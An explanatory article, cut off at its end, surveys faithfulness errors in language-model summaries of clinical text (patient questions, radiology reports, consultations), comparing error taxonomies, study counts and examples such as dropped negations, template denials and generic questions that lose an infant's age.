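# Faithfulness errors in clinical summarization: entity, negation, modifier and low-specificity errors

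## What makes a clinical summary unfaithful?

Clinical summarization means shortening medical text, such as a patient's long message, the detailed part of a radiology report or the transcript of a consultation. Clinicians have always done this by hand, but language models now do a growing share of it. A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything in it. Models can write fluent summaries that change a drug name or a side of the body, or that add or drop a "no", and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell.

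### Three tasks

Patients tend to include a lot of detail when they write to a health service. For *On the Summarization of Consumer Health Questions* (Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, 2019), three medical experts condensed 1,000 messages to the U.S. National Library of Medicine into short questions. Each summary had to be as short as possible while still leading to complete and correct answers. One writer had survived a massive stroke with paralysis on the left side and kept seeing a product named Neuroaid online. The writer believed that the FDA, the US drug regulator, had not approved it, and asked whether anything approved would help. The experts summarized this as "What are treatments for stroke paralysis, including neuroaid?" The summary can leave out the side of the paralysis, since it hardly changes the answer, but it is less clear that it should also leave out the question about approval.

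In a radiology report, the findings section records what the radiologist saw, and a short impression at the end gives the conclusion. Summarization software writes the impression from the findings. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia et al., 2025) reproduces the findings of one chest X-ray, which showed a normal heart, no fluid or air around the lungs, no opacity to suggest pneumonia, some calcified granulomas (small scars) and calcified vessels over the aortic arch. A fair impression might be "No acute disease. Calcified granulomas and aortic arch."

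A consultation is longer and messier than a patient's question. The task is to turn the transcript into a clinical note, or into the part of the note with the doctor's assessment and plan. AI scribes are commercial products that do this from the recorded conversation. In the test data for *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), patient questions averaged 83 tokens (words or pieces of words) and their summaries 14, while dialogues averaged 1,512 tokens and their summaries 211.

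A clinical note also has separate sections for what the patient reports (history) and what the doctor sees or measures (examination). In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. During one telephone consultation, where a physical examination was impossible, the clinician said that this would normally be the time to examine the patient. One scribe's note of the call still had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

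Researchers often score a machine's summary against a reference summary that a human wrote from the same source. In radiology, the reference is the impression that the radiologist wrote at the time. This comparison is convenient, but it measures how closely the summary resembles one person's version. Van Veen and colleagues give a case in which a patient's question mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy" (nerve damage), and the model kept the phrase. The human expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", which means that the diabetes caused the nerve damage, though the patient had not said that. The model's wording is more faithful to the source, even though it looks slightly off when compared with the reference.

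### Copying and writing

Extractive software builds a summary by copying sentences from the source, while abstractive software writes new ones. Copying is safer. *FEQA* (2020), which proposed a faithfulness test based on question answering, found that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences share fewer words with the source.

Copying sentences from the source does not guarantee a faithful summary. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) shows that a copied sentence can lose the context that words like "he", "but" or "that's why" referred to, so that readers connect it to the wrong thing. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) report a medical case with a different cause in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*. Their model, summarizing a hospital stay, copied the advice "Rest - as per assessment" word for word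 from an earlier note. By discharge, the patient was gravely ill and the advice was wrong.

Some older systems mixed the two methods, with a switch at each word between copying from the source and generating. Current language models have no separate copying step. They write everything one token at a time, including the words that happen to match the source. The model takes in the instruction, the source and whatever it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. In symbols, for a source $x$ and a summary made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

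$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. Van Veen and colleagues set it low, at 0.1, because accuracy matters more than variety in a summary.

Summarization models generate text word by word, without comparing a finished statement with the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined systems whose training did not make this comparison either. They were trained to make each successive word of a reference summary probable, and a summary containing a falsehood can still be quite probable. Newer models are also trained on instructions and human feedback, but they still generate text in the same way.

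### Support, truth and completeness

Maynez and colleagues defined hallucination for news summaries, and their definitions carried over into medicine. They say a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the source, though paraphrase and anything a reader could infer are allowed. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. One of their intrinsic examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The source article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he had held it.

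*FAMESUMM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which catalogues errors in medical summaries, defines intrinsic and extrinsic errors a little differently. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error is a statement that a reader cannot infer from it. By these definitions, the Khan sentence would be extrinsic, because the article does not rule it out. Testing for contradiction suits clinical text, since a doctor can show that a summary contradicts the source by pointing to a line. In an example from Aali and colleagues, a model's impression of a chest X-ray includes "Suggestive of pneumonia", but the findings rule out pneumonia, so the error is intrinsic. (They asked for deliberate mistakes in most of their test outputs, so it may not be a natural slip.) An invented physical examination is extrinsic if nobody on the call mentioned examining, but intrinsic if the clinician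 said that an examination was impossible.

A statement can be true and still be unfaithful to its source. One summarizer that Maynez and colleagues tested correctly added the year 2016 to the London mayoral election, though the article gave no year. They favoured tolerating accurate additions that improve a summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. Medical notes give a reason to be stricter. A note of a telephone call may describe a rash accurately, but nobody examined the rash, and the next doctor will take the description for an observation. A faithful note can also be wrong, as when a patient misremembers a dose and the note records what the patient said.

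How much inference counts as support is a matter of judgment, such as whether a note may list diabetes because the patient mentioned insulin. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor's research team in which relabelling reasonable clinical inference as supported changed the share of flagged notes by a factor of nearly four. Studies also define "hallucination" differently. Van Veen and colleagues use it only for invented information and classify altered facts and misread ambiguities separately, whereas Aali and colleagues also count misidentified details as hallucinations. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

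Completeness is separate from faithfulness. An omission is an important fact in the source that the summary leaves out, and a summary can omit a great deal even when the source supports every sentence in it. Van Veen and colleagues asked doctors separately which summary captured more of the important information and which contained less false information. Automated checkers do not always make this distinction. Fox and colleagues mention a UK regulator's trial in which a language model judging radiology impressions classified omissions as lack of support, while radiologists considered the two distinct.

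An omission can still mislead by changing what the remaining words suggest. One of the hospital summaries that Adams and colleagues studied mentions that the patient is walking but leaves out the walker. They classify such cases as "missing details", where the summary omits information about something it mentions and the omission could give a wrong idea of what happened to the patient.

### One source, five faults

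The following source is constructed, as are the summaries after it.

> A 4-year-old boy has had a sore throat for two days. He has no trouble breathing. His left tonsil is slightly swollen. The doctor will swab his throat and prescribe penicillin if the swab shows streptococcus.

| Type of error | Faulty summary | What a reader would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Entity error: a wrong drug, disease, body part, person or number | Boy, 4, sore throat. Swab; penicillamine if it shows streptococcus. | The boy may get penicillamine, a drug for Wilson's disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. |
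| Entity relation error: the right entities, joined in the wrong way | Boy, 4, sore throat. Penicillin; throat swab if it does not help. | Treatment comes first, and the test is a fallback. |
| Negation error: a negation dropped or added, so that an absent finding becomes present or the reverse | Boy, 4, sore throat and trouble breathing. Swab planned. | The airway may be closing, and the child needs emergency care. |
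| Modifier error: a changed or lost word of severity, location, size, time or certainty | Boy, 4, sore throat, left tonsil severely swollen. Swab planned. | There may be an abscess behind the tonsil. |
| Low-specificity error: a summary too general for the case | Patient with a sore throat. Swab planned, antibiotic if positive. | Nothing definite, though many readers will picture an adult. |

The wrong drug, the reversed order of test and treatment, the missing "no" and the exaggerated swelling are intrinsic errors because they contradict the source. If the summary ended with "Return if symptoms worsen," which nobody said in this consultation, that would be an extrinsic error. It would also be a template error, in which a model writes a stock sentence, common in the training data, where it does not fit the case. A reader would wrongly conclude that the boy's parents had received safety advice.

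Real cases fit these types less neatly, and modifier errors are the hardest to classify. Zhang and colleagues list modifier error among the intrinsic errors but don't define it or give an example. Work on radiology reports is more specific. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) separates errors of location (side, lobe or region) from errors of severity. *ReportQA* (2026) grades the certainty of a finding as definite, probable, possible or unlikely, and also has fields for severity and for how long a disease has been developing. Aali and colleagues use separate categories for overstating and understating urgency, severity or confidence.

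Still, the same error can fit more than one category. In its instructions to the models that check reports, *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) gives "normal instead of cancer" as an example of wrong severity, but someone else might well call it a negation error. The paper lists lung cancer in place of bone cancer as a wrong site, though it is just as much a wrong body part, and hence an entity error.

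### The borderline case of low specificity

Zhang and colleagues classify low specificity as an extrinsic error, which they define as a fact that a reader cannot infer from the source. In their example, a parent wants to know what to give an 8-month-old for constant vomiting, and the model summarizes the question as "What are the treatments for vomiting?" The classification fits their definition poorly, because a reader can infer the summary's question from the parent's. The summary adds nothing, so the error is closer to an omission.

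But a summary is meant to lose detail, so not every omission is an error. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, 2019) offers a workable test, which it uses to match new questions with older ones that already have answers. The paper defines a long question as entailing a shorter one if anything that answers the shorter one also answers the long one, at least in part. It uses the example of a 75-year-old who has had ringing in the ears for some twenty years and asks for the latest news on the condition. Shortening this to "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?" drops the age harmlessly, because any answer will also serve the patient. The question about the vomiting baby fails the test because answers to the general question can include drugs for adults that nobody should give to an infant. Deciding whether the age can be dropped therefore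 takes medical knowledge of the possible answers.

The test applies to questions, but notes and impressions consist of statements. For these, the nearest equivalent is probably to ask whether everything a clinician might reasonably do based on the summary would also be right for the patient described in the original. The vague summary of the boy's sore throat fails this test. Advice for an adult might include aspirin, which doctors avoid giving to children because of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the liver and brain.

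## Which errors appear when three kinds of medical text are compared?

The sore-throat summaries are made up. Zhang and colleagues collected real ones in 2023. They randomly sampled English health questions, English radiology reports and Chinese online consultations, used software to summarize each text, and checked the results by hand. The consultations were typed chats between patients and doctors on Chunyu-Doctor, a telemedicine site, and the doctor's closing summary served as the reference.

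Some of the systems were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, but far smaller. The team had fine-tuned them by training existing models further on examples of the task. The other system was a pointer-generator network, an older design that both copies words from the source and generates new ones. The team counted faithfulness errors in 47% of the summaries.

| Type | Example | Share | Count, if out of 400 |
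|---|---|---|---|
| Entity relation (intrinsic) | The doctor advised a test for mycoplasma, then erythromycin if positive. The summary has the patient "get checked for erythromycin". | 5.25% | 21 |
| Negation (intrinsic) | The doctor wrote that pneumoconiosis does not show up in its latency period. The summary has the opposite. | 3.50% | 14 |
| Entity (intrinsic) | A patient 176 cm tall becomes 1717 cm tall. | 3.00% | 12 |
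| Question (intrinsic) | A parent asks whether poor control of a condition could cause cerebral palsy in the baby. The summary states that it could. | 0.75% | 3 |
| Template (extrinsic) | "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process", where the reference suggests a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). | 18.00% | 72 |
| Extraneous fact (extrinsic) | The summary rules out "active or latent tuberculosis". The reference rules out tuberculosis on the X-ray. | 14.50% | 58 |
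| Low specificity (extrinsic) | The question about the vomiting baby loses the baby. | 2.00% | 8 |

Nearly three quarters of the errors were extrinsic, mostly stock sentences and added facts. Among the intrinsic errors, the summary in the erythromycin case correctly mentions the drug and a test but connects them wrongly. Erythromycin is an antibiotic used to treat Mycoplasma, a bacterium that causes chest infections. The height of 1717 cm looks like an accidental repetition of the digits 17, which are also the patient's age. Nobody would believe this height, so it is less dangerous than a plausible error such as 167 cm.

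Pneumoconiosis is a lung disease caused by breathing dust. In Chinese, the faulty summary repeats the patient's question word for word, without the final particle that makes it a question. The model appears to have copied the question without using the doctor's answer. The cerebral palsy summary also turns a patient's question into a statement, but it has a different label. The label seems to depend on whether the text included a "no" from the doctor that contradicted the summary.

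A summary can also add a negation that the source doesn't contain. Penn State's article on the research, *Improving efficiency, reliability of AI medical summarization tools*, describes a doctor who prescribed a drug three times a day and a summary that told the patient not to take it.

The table pools all three kinds of text, so it doesn't show which errors occur in which kind. Zhang and colleagues give only hints about this. They say negation errors were more common in the Chinese consultations than in the English questions. All four of their examples of intrinsic errors come from the consultations, and all three of their examples of extrinsic errors come from the English texts.

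Their example of a template error is from radiology, where the models had about 91,500 reports from which to learn stock sentences. Doctors on the telemedicine site also used stock endings, such as an invitation to follow their account and ask more questions. The team removed consultations whose reference summary was only such a template, which left 1,922 of 2,251. If those consultations had stayed in, the models would probably have made more template errors on consultations.

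### Problems with the count

The percentages do not fit the stated sample size. Zhang and colleagues describe 100 samples from each collection, 300 in all, but 5.25% of 300 is 15.75 summaries. With a total of 400, every percentage gives a whole number of summaries. Penn State mentions between 100 and 200 summaries from each collection, which fits 400 better than 300.

One collection may have supplied 200 summaries. The radiology test reports came in two sets, named after Indiana and Stanford, so perhaps the team took 100 from each. Or they may have run two systems on the same consultations. The extra hundred summaries would weight the pooled figures towards one kind of text.

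The seven counts add up to 188, which is exactly 47% of 400. Either the checkers assigned each faulty summary only one error type, so any second error in it went uncounted, or 188 is the number of errors and fewer than 47% of the summaries were faulty.

This sum includes no modifier errors. Zhang and colleagues name the type, but the table in the published conference paper has no row for it. The checkers may have found none, but more likely they counted some under other types. In the tuberculosis example, the team marked "latent" as an extraneous fact, but the word is an adjective describing the state of a disease, so adding it could just as well be a modifier error. The study therefore gives no rate for modifier errors and isn't evidence that they are rare.

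The extrinsic examples have a different weakness because the table shows all three beside the reference summary but omits the source. A radiologist's findings can easily include something that the impression leaves out, and a summary that mentions it is still faithful. Zhang and colleagues also found that some references contained medical terms absent from the source, and they treated those references as suspect when training their own model.

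The missing source matters most for the template example. The findings almost certainly mentioned the effusion, since the radiologist put it in the impression. If so, "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" probably contradicts the source, which would make the error intrinsic. The sentence also denies a finding that was present, as a negation error does. Many stock sentences in radiology are denials, so some of the 72 template errors may be negation errors, and the 3.5% for negation is probably too low.

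The smaller counts are also too low to rank. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.5% to 7.9% for 21 cases in 400 and about 2.1% to 5.8% for 14 cases, so the data do not establish that relation errors outnumber negation errors. Zhang and colleagues do not report how far the checkers agreed with each other.

The 47% depends heavily on the mix of systems the team ran. In a separate test on 100 consultations, at least two of three doctors judged 82 summaries from a fine-tuned transformer faithful, but only 22 from the pointer-generator network.

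### The same error under different schemes

Some of these difficulties come from the categories. Zhang and colleagues extended a list of error categories for news summaries from Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. That list follows the parts of a statement: the predicate (what happens or holds), its main participants, and circumstances such as time, place, manner and modality (words like "may").

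Suppose an article reports that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. In FRANK, a summary with "rejected" instead of "approved" has a predicate error, one with "COVID-19" instead of "Ebola" has an entity error, and one with "2014" instead of "2019" has a circumstance error. FRANK also has types for pronouns with a wrong or missing antecedent, incorrect links between statements (such as steps in the wrong order), information from outside the article, and sentences too ungrammatical to understand.

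Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowd workers annotate each sentence of 2,250 summaries, and a sentence could have several types of error. Sixty percent of the summaries contained at least one error. The most common types were entity errors (36%) and outside information (27%).

The workers agreed moderately well on whether a sentence was factual, with a kappa of 0.58. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) Kappa for the type of error was only 0.39, even on sentences that all three workers considered wrong. They often disagreed about whether a wrong predicate was outside information, because they differed on whether a reader could check it against the article. The medical study's division between intrinsic and extrinsic errors depends on the same judgment.

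Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, take the patient's record as their starting point instead. CuraView is software that checks each sentence of a hospital discharge summary against the electronic record. It has types for a wrong diagnosis, medication, test result, measurement (such as blood pressure) or time, for a reversed negation, and for an invented fact. It also grades the evidence for each sentence:

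- E1: the record supports the sentence explicitly.
- E2: the record supports it indirectly, as when long-term metformin implies diabetes.
- E3: the record has nothing to support it.
- E4: the record contradicts it.

An invented fact gets E3 and every other error gets E4. Intrinsic and extrinsic errors thus remain separate, under new names.

The table below sorts some faults by the published definitions of each scheme. A few of the placements are debatable.

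| Fault in the summary | Zhang and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "no" disappears | Negation | Predicate | Negation |
| Erythromycin becomes a test | Entity relation | Predicate | Medication, if anything |
| Treatment comes before the test | Entity relation | Link between statements | Time |
| The dose is wrong | Entity | Entity | Medication |
| "She has diabetes", when her mother has it | Entity | Coreference | Diagnosis |
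| Chest pain becomes severe chest pain | Modifier, named but not counted | Entity or circumstance | No type |
| A possible pneumonia becomes definite | Modifier, named but not counted | Circumstance | Diagnosis, perhaps |
| An infant's age disappears from a question | Low specificity | No type | No type |
| The summary adds a follow-up scan | Extraneous fact or template | Outside information | Invented fact |

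FRANK has categories for errors in how sentences connect, which the medical scheme mostly counts as entity and relation errors. It has no separate category for negation. Pagnoni and colleagues class a negated sentence as a predicate error, along with every other wrong verb. They also split what a clinician would call modifiers, putting a participant's attributes under entity errors and places and times under circumstance errors. FRANK cannot be used to mark a summary as too general, because such a summary contains no false statement to annotate.

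CuraView's error types are more useful to a hospital deciding what to check first because they separate a wrong dose from a wrong blood pressure, whereas Zhang and colleagues would class both as entity errors. However, CuraView's types work poorly for anything that lacks its own field in the record.

In one test, Ye and colleagues changed "chest pain" to "severe chest pain" and replaced "No cardiac disease history" with a history of heart attack. The software detected the false history but missed "severe", which they attribute to the record having no measurement to compare such a word with. A checker that compared the summary with the original sentence would at least have detected the added word.

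### Error types in newer models

The small models of 2023 are now outdated, but few later studies cover all three kinds of text. In *uMedSum*, Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and three smaller models on patients' questions, radiology reports and English doctor-patient dialogues. They compared automatic scores and did not sort the errors by type. They concluded that the models did best on questions and had particular difficulty with dialogues.

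The scores are less clear than that. For GPT-4 with a plain prompt, the three measures that compare a summary with its source put the texts in three different orders:

| Measure | Questions | Radiology | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (whether the summary follows from the source) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| SummaC (also based on entailment, calculated differently) | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| QuestEval (based on asking and answering questions about the texts) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

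We can't tell from these figures which kind of text is hardest to summarize faithfully, because each kind comes first on one measure and last on another. Entailment is also an awkward test when the summary is a question, since a question makes no statement that could follow from the source text.

An example from the same study suggests that newer models still produce stock denials. The findings of a chest X-ray include a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), but the summary contains the sentence "No pneumothorax." According to the summary, someone also advised the staff to repeat the scan, which the findings don't mention. Under the 2023 scheme, a checker could classify the denial as a template error or a negation error, and would also have to classify the added advice.

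Invented content still seems to be more common than altered content, though the evidence is thin. Ye and colleagues ran their detector on discharge summaries that Meditron-7B, an open medical model, wrote for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences, labelling 38 as invented facts and one as a negation error. No doctor checked these flags. The labels are also doubtful, because on planted errors the detector's F1 score (where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score) was 0.11 for invented facts and 0.15 for negation.

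*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) has better evidence on one kind of text, plain-language summaries of radiology reports for patients. Two radiologists and GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, assessed summaries of 105 reports. At least two of the three found a hallucination in 66 of them. A manual count then found 100 hallucinations in these 66:

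| Unsupported content | Number |
|---|---|
| Follow-up recommendation | 45 |
| Added reasoning | 15 |
| Word of confidence | 12 |
| Added detail | 11 |
| Descriptor | 9 |
| Location | 6 |
| Disease or abnormality | 2 |
| Body part | 0 |

Invented diseases have almost disappeared from this list. Errors in expressions of confidence, descriptors and locations make up 27 of the 100 cases, and most would count as modifier errors, which have no row in the 2023 table. The study counted only hallucinations, so the list can't show whether dropped negations have also become rare.

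Advice is by far the largest group, but none of the three schemes separates it from other additions. A patient may well act on an invented recommendation for a follow-up scan, but an invented detail about a normal finding may change nothing. Ye and colleagues left discharge instructions out of their main evaluation because advice of this kind is hard to check against the sentences in a record.

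## What is lost when patients' questions are shortened?

Patients' messages in the standard test collections average about sixty words, and their summaries about ten. That leaves room for a disease and perhaps one fact about the patient, and software often leaves out the wrong details.

### From a message to a question

Researchers at the U.S. National Library of Medicine took up this task because the extra detail in patients' messages misleads software that searches for answers. *Overview of the MEDIQA 2021 Shared Task on Summarization* (Ben Abacha, Mrabet and colleagues, 2021) reports that question answering improved by 58% when experts shortened the messages by hand. MeQSum, a set of 1,000 messages and summaries from Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, became the usual training set. A medical doctor checked every summary and replaced the incorrect ones.

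In the MEDIQA 2021 competition, 22 teams entered the task of summarizing questions. The organisers suggested the MeQSum dataset for training and had experts summarize 50 new questions for practice and 80 for the test (later papers say 100). All the teams fine-tuned existing transformers. The organisers ranked teams by ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with the reference. The winning team, from Alibaba, scored 0.161, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.137. The stated aim of summarizing the questions was to find correct answers, but ROUGE-2 doesn't test whether the summaries lead to them.

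### The missing baby

In Zhang and colleagues' example of a vomiting baby, the expert wrote "What can I give my 8-month-old for constant vomiting?" The model's question about treatments for vomiting leaves out the baby's age, the word "constant" and the fact that a parent wants something to give the child.

For an adult, an ordinary answer would cover rest, small sips of fluid and perhaps a medicine, such as bismuth subsalicylate (the active ingredient in Pepto-Bismol) or prescription promethazine. Both medicines are wrong for this baby. Bismuth subsalicylate is related to aspirin and raises the same concern about Reye's syndrome. The US label for promethazine warns against giving it to children under two because it can fatally suppress their breathing.

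The main danger for a vomiting infant is dehydration, so the usual advice is small, frequent amounts of breast milk, formula or oral rehydration solution. If the vomiting doesn't stop, a doctor needs to see the child. At this age the cause can be intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. A general article on vomiting may well have a paragraph about babies, but nothing in the short question would lead a clinician or a search program to look for it.

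### Why models write the generic question

A 2019 study by Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman already showed details being lost when patients' questions were summarized. They trained a pointer-generator network on sets of 500, 5,155 and 8,014 pairs of questions and summaries. One test message came from someone with stage 3 kidney failure, who asked what to eat, whether drinking lots of water would help and whether there was a book about the disease. With the smallest training set, the network produced "what are the treatments for failure?" With the largest, it produced "what are the treatments for kidney failure?" Only the summary from the 5,155-pair set kept the stage and the question about food, by copying the start of the message. None kept the question about water, which matters because people with advanced kidney disease often have to limit fluids.

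Much of this loss probably comes from the training method, which rewards a network for making each word of the reference summary probable. "What are the treatments for" can begin a summary of many different messages, but a particular age or disease stage fits only a few. When it is unclear which details belong in the summary, a model will do best on average by writing only the stock opening and the name of the disease.

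The search for the most probable summary adds to the effect. The 2019 program kept the four most probable partial summaries at each step. Every extra word multiplies a summary's probability by a number below one, so unless a program corrects for length, a detail must be very probable to be included. The paper doesn't report how often the stock opening occurs in MeQSum, but the output "what are the treatments for nulytely?" suggests that the opening strongly influenced the program. NuLYTELY is itself a drug, which people drink to empty the bowel before a colonoscopy.

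Experts' summaries can be just as generic, and models learn from them. The examples below come from Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, from Ben Abacha and colleagues, and from *Focus-Driven Contrastive Learning for Medical Question Summarization* (2022).

| What the writer mentioned | Expert's summary | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems that may cause pseudogout (a joint disease), how to treat them, and whether calcium supplements are unwise | "what are the treatments for pseudogout?" | The underlying problems and the calcium |
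| A son with gender dysphoria who shuts himself in his room and has had "bad thoughts" | "Where can I find information on treatment and resources for gender dysphoria?" | The son's state of mind |
| Compressed nerves in the neck, and whether this requires surgery | "How can I get rid of pain caused by foraminal stenosis and nerve compression?" | The question about surgery |
| Symptoms like dementia, in someone on an anticholinergic drug since 2008 | "What tests are used to diagnose dementia?" | The drug |

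The "bad thoughts" may be suicidal, and a clinician who saw only the summary wouldn't know to ask about them. In the dementia case, the drug is a possible cause, since anticholinergics can cause confusion and memory loss. The library's search system received only the short question. Its answer lists treatable conditions that doctors should rule out, such as depression, thyroid trouble and vitamin B12 deficiency, but the list doesn't include medicines. These summaries arguably break the experts' own rule that a summary must lead to complete and correct answers.

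Overlap scores do little to discourage vague summaries. Two of the three networks reproduced the pseudogout reference word for word, which earns a perfect score even though the summary omits the calcium. "What are the treatments for vomiting?" shares three words with its reference, while the more specific "How do you treat a baby with persistent vomiting?" shares only one.

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman also graded 50 summaries from each network by hand. Between the middle and largest training sets, the ROUGE-1 score (based on single words) rose from 42.8% to 44.2%, but the manual score fell from 46% to 37%. The fall could be due to chance with samples this small, but the manual scores give no evidence that the higher ROUGE-1 score reflects better summaries.

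The MEDIQA organisers compared ROUGE with two measures that use language models to judge similarity of meaning. The correlations were between 0.19 and 0.37 for questions, and 0.66 or higher for the competition's other two tasks. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that short questions leave more room for paraphrases that have the same meaning but share few words.

### Too precise, or about something else

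A summary can also be more specific than the message supports. One writer described an outbreak of red, raised sores on the back, shoulder and arms, with "raised bulbs of liquid", and asked about treatment. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020 that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on ten examples of the task, summarized the message as "What are the treatments for a skin infection caused by staphylococcus bacteria".

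Staphylococcus can cause blisters, but so can shingles, poison ivy and many other things. Antibiotics may be right for a staph infection and antivirals for shingles, but neither helps against poison ivy. The summary replaced the patient's open question with a diagnosis that nobody had made. This error is harder to notice than vagueness because the summary reads as if someone had examined the skin.

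Three other systems, including the one Zhang and colleagues built to be more faithful, wrote "What are the treatments for raised bulbs of liquid?" The paper presents this as the good version. This question has no invented details, but it leaves out the red sores and where they are, which a doctor would use to tell the possible causes apart. It could count as a low-specificity error under the paper's definition.

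Three doctors judged summaries of 100 patients' questions in the same study. At least two of them considered 60 of GPT-3's summaries faithful, compared with 71 from PEGASUS, a fine-tuned transformer, and 76 from PEGASUS with the new training method. All three considered only 37 of GPT-3's summaries faithful. The doctors also found that GPT-3 added more unsupported material than the others.

Other summaries change the patient's question. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman distinguish a question's focus, meaning its main entity, from its type, such as treatment, cause or diet. Among the errors in 50 summaries from the network they trained on the most data, 38% were a missing or wrong focus, 31% were a wrong type, and 7% were a type that made no sense for the focus, as with NuLYTELY. The remaining 24% were summaries that were too long or incomplete.

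Shortening a patient's question can change the type of question. In the COVID-19 message in the MEDIQA test set, the writer had tested positive and asked how long to quarantine, how long the infection would stay contagious and when it would be safe to return to work. One system in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues shortened this to "What is the incubation period for covid-19?" The incubation period runs from infection to the first symptoms, so knowing it doesn't help someone who has already tested positive decide when to return to work. The writer could also easily mistake it for the isolation period.

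Another system, using the method from *Focus-Driven Contrastive Learning for Medical Question Summarization*, wrote "What are the treatments for covid-19?" The method is meant to keep a model on the focus of the question. The summary has the right focus, COVID-19, but a stock opening replaced the rest of the question. GPT-3 did better here, producing a question about how long the person would be contagious.

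### Newer models

Recent models still produce wrong questions. In *FocusMed*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the MEDIQA data. One patient asked whether symptoms might be connected with the drug methotrexate. The model's summary left out the drug and became a question about side effects in general. Another patient asked about a link between multiple chemical sensitivity and toxicity from gadolinium, a metal in some MRI contrast agents. The model reduced this to a question about what causes the sensitivity.

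Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by having a model first list at most two drugs and two symptoms from the message. A program checks the list against the message, and a second model trains on the list and message together. With this step and a selection among four candidate summaries, the SummaC score rose to 0.60, from 0.53 for the best plainly fine-tuned model. Because the list covers only drugs and symptoms, it would not help keep the 8-month-old's age in the summary.

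The finished system also dropped a number, describing flu-like symptoms only as prolonged where the expert had asked about symptoms lasting longer than 13 days. This seems less serious than losing the baby's age, since much of the advice would be the same, but a doctor would still want to know whether the symptoms had lasted two weeks or six months.

A 2026 competition brought in larger models. Its call for entries, LREC's *ArchEHR-QA 2026*, cites the workload from patients' inbox messages as the motive. In one task, software had to turn a patient's message into a clinician's question of at most 15 words. The messages are modelled on real ones, according to the *ArchEHR-QA* dataset page. Thirteen teams entered this task, which was tested on 47 cases. The overall score averaged four measures of similarity to a question written by a clinician, including MEDCON, which counts shared medical concepts.

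The winning entry, described by Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026) in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 31.2 overall but only 18.7 on MEDCON. The runner-up scored 30.8 overall and 27.9 on MEDCON, so the winner kept noticeably fewer of the medical terms. In an example from the paper, a patient with a "dull to deep pain" listed trihexyphenidyl, Thorazine and cocaine. The clinician's question kept all three drugs, but Gemini's left them out: "What are the potential causes of the patient's persistent chest pain?" Cocaine can cause a heart attack even in a young person, so leaving it out is a serious omission.

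The way teams set up their models encourages such losses. The prompt in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) limits the model to a single core question with no added context. Hosen and colleagues cut off every output at 15 words, which can remove details about the patient because in English these often come at the end. In *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Irankhah and Fodeh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o propose questions, then chose the one closest to the patterns in the clinicians' practice questions. This selection step brings back the stock question.

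Several teams also guarded against false precision. The sebis prompt forbids new information, Irankhah and Fodeh allow only what the patient stated, and Hosen and colleagues prohibit diagnostic language. Such rules might have prevented the staphylococcus summary, but they don't stop a model from leaving out details. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, however, told their model, GPT-4.1, to keep the names of procedures, drugs and conditions exactly, though their list doesn't mention age either. They came fourth overall and second on MEDCON, with a score of 25.6.

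Hosen and colleagues tested how shortening a patient's question affects the later search for evidence. They asked Gemini to find the sentences in a hospital record that clinicians had marked as essential for answering the patient. Given the full message, it found 74% of them, but only 51% of the sentences it picked were essential. Given a short clinical question, it found 64%, and 61% of its picks were essential. With the short question, Gemini picked fewer nonessential sentences but missed another tenth of the essential ones. The practice set had only 20 cases, so the exact figures mean little.

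These papers from 2025 and 2026 report automatic scores and single examples. In none of them do doctors count the errors in summaries of patients' questions by type, so there is little evidence of how often a current model drops a decisive detail.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Researchers disagree about whether an over-general question is unfaithful at all. Zhang and colleagues count it as unfaithful, while Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman treat an incomplete summary as a failure to summarize properly. Liu and colleagues have a language model, DeepSeek-R1, break the message and the summary into single facts, and then calculate two scores:

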